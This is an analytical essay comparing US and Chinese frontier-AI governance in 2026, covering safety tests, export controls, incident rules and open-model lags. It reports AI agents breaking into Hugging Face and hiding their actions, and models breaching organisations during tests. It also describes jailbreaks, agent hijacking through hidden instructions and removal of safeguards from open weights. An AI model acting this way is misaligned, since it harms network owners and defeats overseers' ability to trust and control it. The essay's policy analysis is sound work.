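Chinese officials also have informal power beyond what these rules give them. Guidance from Beijing was enough to hold back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, and an official could probably halt a training run with a phone call. But the official would first need to know of a reason to halt it, and none of these rules requires a company to report that a model still in training has learned to hack.

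### Release in China

The Hangzhou company needs a security assessment and registration before it can offer the model to the public. The 2023 measures require both for any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. The company first tests the model or pays another firm to do it. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration then tries out the model, and the national office decides whether to register it. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

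TC260-003, a technical document issued by the regulator's standards committee in February 2024, sets out what a company has to show. It became the basis for a national standard the following year. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those that reviewers try. Another 500 are questions that the model should answer, many of them about China's political system, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

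The list of 31 risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The document also advises developers to watch for longer-term dangers, including self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. As a result, officials can know in detail how a registered model discusses Chinese history without knowing how well it writes malware. The content rules may still help a little with catastrophic risk, because a developer that has learned to make a model refuse political questions can use similar methods for questions about nerve agents.

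China deals with catastrophic risk mainly through guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covered loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The government issued version 3.0 a year later at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The new version emphasizes agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and covers excessive permissions, malicious instructions and leaked login details, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. But Chinese regulators sometimes turn guidance into technical standards and then expect applicants to meet them, so a sensible developer would treat the framework as a warning of what may become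 required.

In July 2026, China added binding rules for services that imitate a person, such as AI companions. A draft from December 2025 dealt largely with emotional dependence and the protection of children, and would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their personalised agents on 15 July, the day the final rules took effect (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). The rules may not be the only reason, since Doubao called the closure a product adjustment and a commentator told Ma and Zhang that such agents also made little money.

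Officials do punish companies for breaking the content rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator penalised several apps in 2026, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated material properly. No comparable Chinese case involves a developer that failed to test for dangerous abilities, which is unsurprising because no binding rule requires such tests.

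### Release in the United States

SB 53 requires the company in San Francisco to publish a report by the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. No official needs to approve the report, and California can't block the release because of what is in it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

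Some states also want outsiders to check the companies' work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out Illinois, whose SB 315 deals with frontier developers, for requiring safety audits. California has enacted a process for validating AI auditors, which is close to the original idea of its SB 813, a 2025 bill under which the state would approve private organisations to inspect AI systems. Very few people outside the developers know how to examine a frontier model, so California's attempt to decide who is qualified may matter more than the legal duty to hire an auditor.

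Federal testing is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but only mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

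Trump had cancelled a signing event for an earlier draft in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). His reasoning fits the race model, since he thinks the United States is ahead and still believes precautions would slow the country too much.

The same preference for voluntary measures shaped the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to bring in an outside auditor and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's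 *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and leaves open what an auditor has to test.

At a White House meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The order is slightly odd, because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. Still, the deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company is late. A company that lies about its safety measures also takes a legal risk, since SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices.

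### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing system, but ten days after Trump signed it, his administration forced a frontier model off the market.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order could cover foreigners in the United States because American export rules have long treated releasing controlled technology to them as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement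 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials believed somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement if Anthropic failed to do so, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

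The US government had no licensing law, but it had in effect licensed one company's models on terms that it did not apply to competitors. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls. Officials could fairly answer that a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale leaves no time for hearings, and that they lifted the order within three weeks. But they did not explain the danger, so nobody outside the government could judge whether it was real. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). No public evidence connects the two decisions, but a standing procedure with published criteria would have made it easier to rule out a grudge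 as the motive for the order.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

Four months later China also turned to export law. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list that companies may not export freely, and 23 of them concern AI. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets one of these conditions:

- The developer trained it with at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as California's.
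- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

The hypothetical model meets the first two. The parameter test currently affects Chinese companies more. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and no released Chinese model above the computing threshold.

The draft bans exports of some technologies outright, rather than requiring a licence. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, these include AI systems that have high success rates at running malicious code, escaping the closed environments where developers test them, or copying themselves. These are among the abilities that researchers look for when they study loss of control, and the ban would probably be China's closest equivalent to a binding rule on catastrophic AI risk. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls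 aim to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The draft would also require a licence for deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing had that sale reversed. The ministries propose exemptions or automatic licences for technology already in the public domain and for many open-source exports. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must already register before a transfer, because that requirement took effect immediately.

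Both governments thus turned to export controls when they worried about what a frontier model could do. Export controls are an awkward way to make AI safer. A model that escapes its test environment is as dangerous in Hangzhou as in Singapore, but the draft would let a Chinese company keep using it at home. The American directive was aimed at foreigners, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

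### When something goes wrong

Now suppose that a customer asks the model to test the security of its own network. The model wanders into the network of a hospital chain and disables it for two days. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $30 million. The main reporting rules are as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, incident reporting measures of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
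| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| Who must report | The developer | The developer | The operator of the affected network |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) under the Cybersecurity Law |

The Californian developer might not have to report this incident. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and $30 million is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a model that entered the wrong network by mistake did not do that. California's rule would therefore not cover many of the near misses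 that safety engineers would most like to learn from, and it might not cover a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents in July.

China's rule would clearly require a report of the incident, since any direct loss above 5 million yuan is enough. But the hospital chain would have to make the report, as the operator of the network, and it may not know which model attacked it or why. Chinese officials would hear about the damage within hours but might take weeks to learn that an AI system had acted on its own.

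The fines are tiny everywhere compared with the cost of training a frontier system. Chinese officials can also impose much stronger sanctions: suspending a service, closing an app or revoking a business licence. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state official order a dangerous model offline. California's attorney general can sue for the fine, but an emergency shutdown in the United States would depend on the developer's goodwill or on another improvised federal order like the one in June.

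### Will Congress replace the state laws?

The Trump administration has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI than into regulating it. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC has repeatedly pointed out, but pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

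The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it originally barred states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed a version that would leave stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

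Industry groups want one national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Keith's panel that even a three-year ban on state rules would be too long, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, are likely to prefer something like Trahan's version, but Trump can veto it. His Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials he set up in October to coordinate federal policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

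### What the companies have promised in writing

Developers published safety frameworks well before any law required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These documents describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company promises to have in place before a model gains those abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish such a framework. By December 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had counted 12 published frameworks, of which nine came from American companies and none from Chinese companies.

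Chinese developers have jointly made vaguer promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to test their models and set up safety teams. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks in July 2025. Colville reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing, so the Chinese companies may be doing more than they publish.

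Some American AI companies appear to be no more careful than their Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, but xAI and Meta got grades in the D range, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute relies heavily on published documents, which favors companies that habitually disclose more. Even so, the gap between Anthropic and Meta was about as wide as the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

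A published framework is also easy to change, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, but the developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No Chinese law makes a company's own safety promises binding in this way.

### Who could enforce the rules

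Enforcing any of this takes people who understand frontier models. CAISI, which tests models for the federal government, has such people but can't give orders. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. China's internet regulator has plenty of authority and years of experience testing content, but it has shown much less experience with dangerous capabilities. The country is building some of that experience. According to Zerkalo.az, 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in national trials of AI for cyber defence in 2026.

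China writes rules faster than the United States. It has released a new version of its governance framework every September since 2024, while Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. The difference is smaller in an emergency, when the United States can also move quickly. Anthropic had to act on the June directive within hours.

Neither country's regulators are independent. China's Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, so the same institution regulates developers and serves as the country's chief censor. Local governments also invest in companies that officials are supposed to regulate; Hangzhou and Zhuhai both put state money into Zhipu in 2025. In Washington, the worry is that officials are too close to the industry. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate their chief executive in November. They also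 report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chips, though the investigation has not established that they did.

The larger difference is who can challenge the regulators. American companies and campaigners routinely sue the government, newspapers publish what officials would rather hide, and the opposition party can win control of investigations, as it just has. SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report one. In China, users can complain to the regulator about a chatbot, but an employee who took evidence of a dangerous model to a foreign journalist could face prosecution under the state secrets law. Chinese courts don't overrule the Communist Party on matters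 it considers important.

American courts are a weaker check on the most relevant powers than this comparison suggests. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so Anthropic would have found the June directive harder to contest than an ordinary regulation.

### When the state is the danger

A government can use its power over AI developers against its own citizens as well as on their behalf. Human Rights Watch documented in 2019 that police in Xinjiang had used a data system that flagged people for investigation for behaviour such as using too much electricity. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor what their speakers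 write. The registration test is itself a form of political control, since it requires every public chatbot to answer questions about the party in approved ways.

Chinese officials do face some limits. China's privacy law covers government bodies, though with broad exceptions for their official duties. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned the pandemic health codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from traveling. Many were bank customers who wanted to protest over their frozen savings. The public was furious, and the authorities punished five officials. But the party decided what counted as abuse, and it would very likely not have called this abuse if its top leaders had given the order.

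The American government also uses AI in ways that worry civil-liberties groups. In 2025 the State Department began using it to search foreign students' social media accounts for supposed support of Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. US intelligence agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to collect it directly, and AI makes it much easier to search millions of such records. Trump has also tried to influence chatbots' answers. His July 2025 order requires models that federal agencies buy to be free of "ideological bias". That order covers government purchases, whereas China's content rules apply to every service the public can use.

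The constitution, Congress and the press all restrain American officials. According to Lau and colleagues, the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want Congress to investigate in 2027 include federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. American developers can also refuse government demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began partly because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The resulting "supply-chain risk" label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, but the company could challenge the label in court. A Chinese developer would have little room to do the same, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation in China to support the state's intelligence work.

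## Closed American models, open Chinese models

A closed American model is likely to do the first damage with any new ability. It might act against its developer's wishes, a customer might misuse it, or a thief might copy its weights. An open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, gains the same ability some months later. By then people understand the danger better, but users can remove the model's safeguards, and no government can withdraw it the way Washington withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5. Theft of a closed model's weights combines the dangers of both, since the thief gets a frontier model he can alter freely and the defenders may not know he has it.

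The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open ones are Chinese, but companies in both countries release both kinds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists open-weight models from OpenAI and Google, and Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through its own service.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scores about 159. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

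A lag in months is the difference between the release dates of two equally capable models, so the tester first has to decide when two models are equally capable. CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability $\theta_i$ and each task *j* a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model completes the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

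CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by choosing the values that best fit the actual results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June 2026. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks alone, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

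Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), another government tester, also measured hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This figure understates V4-Pro's lag a little, because on the main simulated network V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released.

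Epoch AI has since estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest that open models lag further in hacking. The tests and dates differ, so a gap of a month or two between estimates probably means little. All the 2026 estimates put the best open model four to seven months behind.

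AISI warns against reading too much into its result. It tested only hacking, so its figure doesn't show how soon an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. The figure also doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### What defenders can do with the time

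AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can give early access to the companies that write important software, so that they can find and fix these flaws in their own code before an open model with the same ability appears.

Suppose criminals try 1,000 attacks a month with a closed model whose safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. Six months later, an equally capable open model comes out, and the criminals remove its safeguards. If defenders have fixed 80% of the weaknesses by then, 200 attacks a month succeed. More attacks will succeed with the open model than with the closed one unless defenders have fixed at least 95% of the weaknesses, the share of attacks the closed model's safeguards stopped.

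Real defenders may have much less than six months for the last step. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed it is briefly in more danger than before.

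Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable at these attacks, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with an Anthropic model.

Defenders in China have less time to prepare than those in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, so defenders there mostly have to wait for an open model, which attackers can download the same day. They get earlier access only if a Chinese developer lets them test the model before release. This gives some support to the complaint by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that American models endanger Chinese infrastructure.

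Americans have also used open Chinese models for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection seems right for hospitals, but it applies less to a technology company like Hugging Face, whose engineers can start using a new model during an attack.

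### Tests of Chinese safeguards

Testers look for two main weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, which makes the model more useful to criminals. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads while working for its user, such as an email, and the model follows them. Hijacking matters most to companies that use a model in their business.

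In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights too, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

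GLM-5.2 did much better the following summer. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and it refused most of them both times. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it. Against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models. Its clearest weakness was that it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without any stated bad purpose.

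CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, as ordinary customers get them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters. This comparison is fair if the concern is a criminal who hosts the model himself, but it is a poor measure of how safe Zhipu's own service is. CAISI also left the models' built-in refusals in place, though it acknowledges that an attacker can remove them from an open model. Good results in these tests are therefore more reassuring about the risk from careless users than from determined criminals. AISI didn't need to remove anything from V4-Pro, because the model refused tasks only occasionally and complied when AISI asked again a few times.

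UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger Moonshot model, which the two institutes tested in July after its launch but before the planned publication of its weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The main results were:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks on browser software | 32% | 24% | not given as one figure |
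| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained the most serious kind of control | 0 | not given | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 11 | step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company would probably notice some of the failed attempts. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

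CAISI has a national interest in these results. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI first tested R1, one of the three DeepSeek models, within a week of its release, but indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders kept those early results unpublished for months. Officials therefore decide which test results the public sees.

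Even so, CAISI praised GLM-5.2 where it did well, and AISI reached a similar conclusion about its skill at short hacking tasks. AISI is only a partial check, since Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. A Chinese test of the American models would help balance these assessments, but Chinese institutes would struggle to run one on equal terms. American officials could download GLM-5.2 and test it on their own servers, while nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Mythos unless the company agrees.

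### The American incidents of 2026

The best-known accidents of 2026 involved closed American models. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Australian government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

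Bessent nevertheless said in a television interview in November that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He concluded that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Taken literally, his claim is false. He may have meant only deliberate attacks by criminals, which would exclude the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the students in Hunan who hunted for software flaws used Claude.

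A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Criminals have good reasons to prefer a cheap model that nobody can monitor, and many of those models are Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects malicious users to look for the least restricted model in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage" in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. If he is right, strict safeguards on American models will send some attackers to Chinese ones, and the total number of attacks will fall by less than the number that use American models.

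Bessent gave no figures, and good ones would be hard to produce. The developer of a closed model has records of requests and can publish a report when someone misuses it, as Anthropic did in the Hunan case. But when someone runs an open model on their own machines, investigators may find the damage without learning which model helped cause it. Published cases therefore probably understate the role of open models, but the lack of records also makes it hard for Bessent to know how large that role is.

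### Why few known Chinese incidents prove little

Comparable reports about Chinese developers' own agents are scarce. This could mean that few accidents have happened, or that few have become public.

Suppose a country has had *n* incidents and each has an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The chance that all of them stay hidden is

$$(1 - d)^n$$

If half of all incidents become public, the chance that ten incidents would all stay hidden is about one in a thousand, so an absence of public incidents would be strong evidence of safety. If only 5% become public, that chance is about 60%, and the absence would be almost no evidence of safety.

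The true rate in China is unknown but probably lower than in the United States. China's rules require the operator of the damaged network to report to officials, but the operator may not know that an AI system was involved. American developers also have to worry about journalists, congressional investigators and employees who talk. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could reliably alert each other, both would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

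Foreign victims can reveal some accidents that a developer or its government would prefer to hide. If a Chinese agent had broken into an Australian government portal, Australia could have announced it, as it did with OpenAI's agent. The lack of such announcements is therefore better evidence that Chinese agents have not broken into systems abroad than that they have caused no accidents inside China. Chinese developers may also have had fewer such accidents because their models are worse at long attacks, as the results for Kimi K3 suggest. That explanation would become weaker as their models improved.

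A government that punishes disclosure also makes its own developers look safer than they are. If American companies expect others to treat every admission as proof of American recklessness, they have a reason to admit less. The 2026 incidents show that American developers caused serious accidents and that some of them disclosed them, but the incidents can't show which country's developers have more accidents.

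### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights. Distillation saves effort because the developer's model learns from the answers how to solve problems that the other company spent a lot of money learning to solve.

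American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and without permission. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised measures against "adversarial distillation", according to Herald Business' *US Treasury chief vows probe into Chinese AI models over IP theft*. Bessent said in July that Chinese developers had made "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models, and that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. He called this theft and threatened sanctions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026) reported that he repeated the accusation to Congress in September.

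Neither of Bessent's points is conclusive as he stated it. The number of requests doesn't show what the sender did with the answers. Traces of an American model could come from deliberate copying or from the large amount of text by American models already on the internet, which any developer may collect by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic make similar accusations and may have better evidence because they can see the accounts involved, but they also have a commercial interest in the matter.

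Distillation could explain part of the efficiency of Chinese models, and so could better training methods. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a score of 148 and estimates its training compute at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. GPT-5, which came out five months earlier, scores 150, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 11 times as large.

China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as quoted by ABC News. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, attributed the American allegations to anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*. He credited Chinese progress to innovation, infrastructure and a large market. The industry analyst Xiang Ligang added that American companies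 also benefit from Chinese open-source models. These replies address the accusers' motives and other explanations for China's success, but not how Moonshot or any other company obtained its training data.

Some Americans find the accusation hypocritical. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out that AI labs claim the right to train on other people's work from the internet while forbidding others to train on theirs, according to Pink's *Sjedinjene Države zapretile sankcijama kineskim modelima veštačke inteligencije zbog krađe intelektualne svojine*. His argument is about fairness and has little bearing on safety, since a copied hacking ability is equally dangerous whether or not the copying was theft.

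For safety, it matters more whether the copier also gets the safeguards. Training on another model's answers doesn't copy the monitoring, the separate filters or the account bans, because they aren't part of the answers. It may teach the new model to refuse similar requests, but a developer that wants a helpful model can leave refusals out of the training data, and someone who later downloads the weights can remove any refusals the model learned.

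The tests are consistent with this account but don't prove it. GLM-5.2 refuses requests that sound criminal but helps develop attacks when the request doesn't mention a crime. It might have copied this behavior from American models, or Zhipu might have trained it that way independently.

Safeguards on the original model may also limit what others can copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind the American models at attacking software. This may be because a closed model that refuses to write an attack gives the copier nothing to learn from. If so, American developers who block such requests also protect people who aren't their customers, though Chinese developers can still improve their models' attack skills through their own training.

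### Restrictions on who may use the models

Each country's AI policy now includes attempts to control who uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict access in China, and the US government went further for a few weeks in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* mentions that suspension alongside the chip controls and the accusation of "industrial-scale distillation". Limits on access could reduce misuse and copying by foreigners, but they also keep foreign defenders from using the models, and nationality does not reliably show who is dangerous.

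By July 2026 the US government was also exploring whether to restrict American companies' use of open-weight Chinese models, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent raised the milder possibility of making companies tell their customers when they use one. A restriction would protect American companies from hijacking and from dependence on a Chinese supplier. It would do very little to stop attackers, who can download the weights anyway and have no reason to obey the rule. It might also take a useful tool away from defenders, as it would have if it had applied to Hugging Face in July.

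In the same month, Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the country's best models. A week earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi had presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI and promised training for developing countries. October's export-control draft reflects both aims. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion, but the proposed exemptions for open-source exports might still let the company publish the model's successor.

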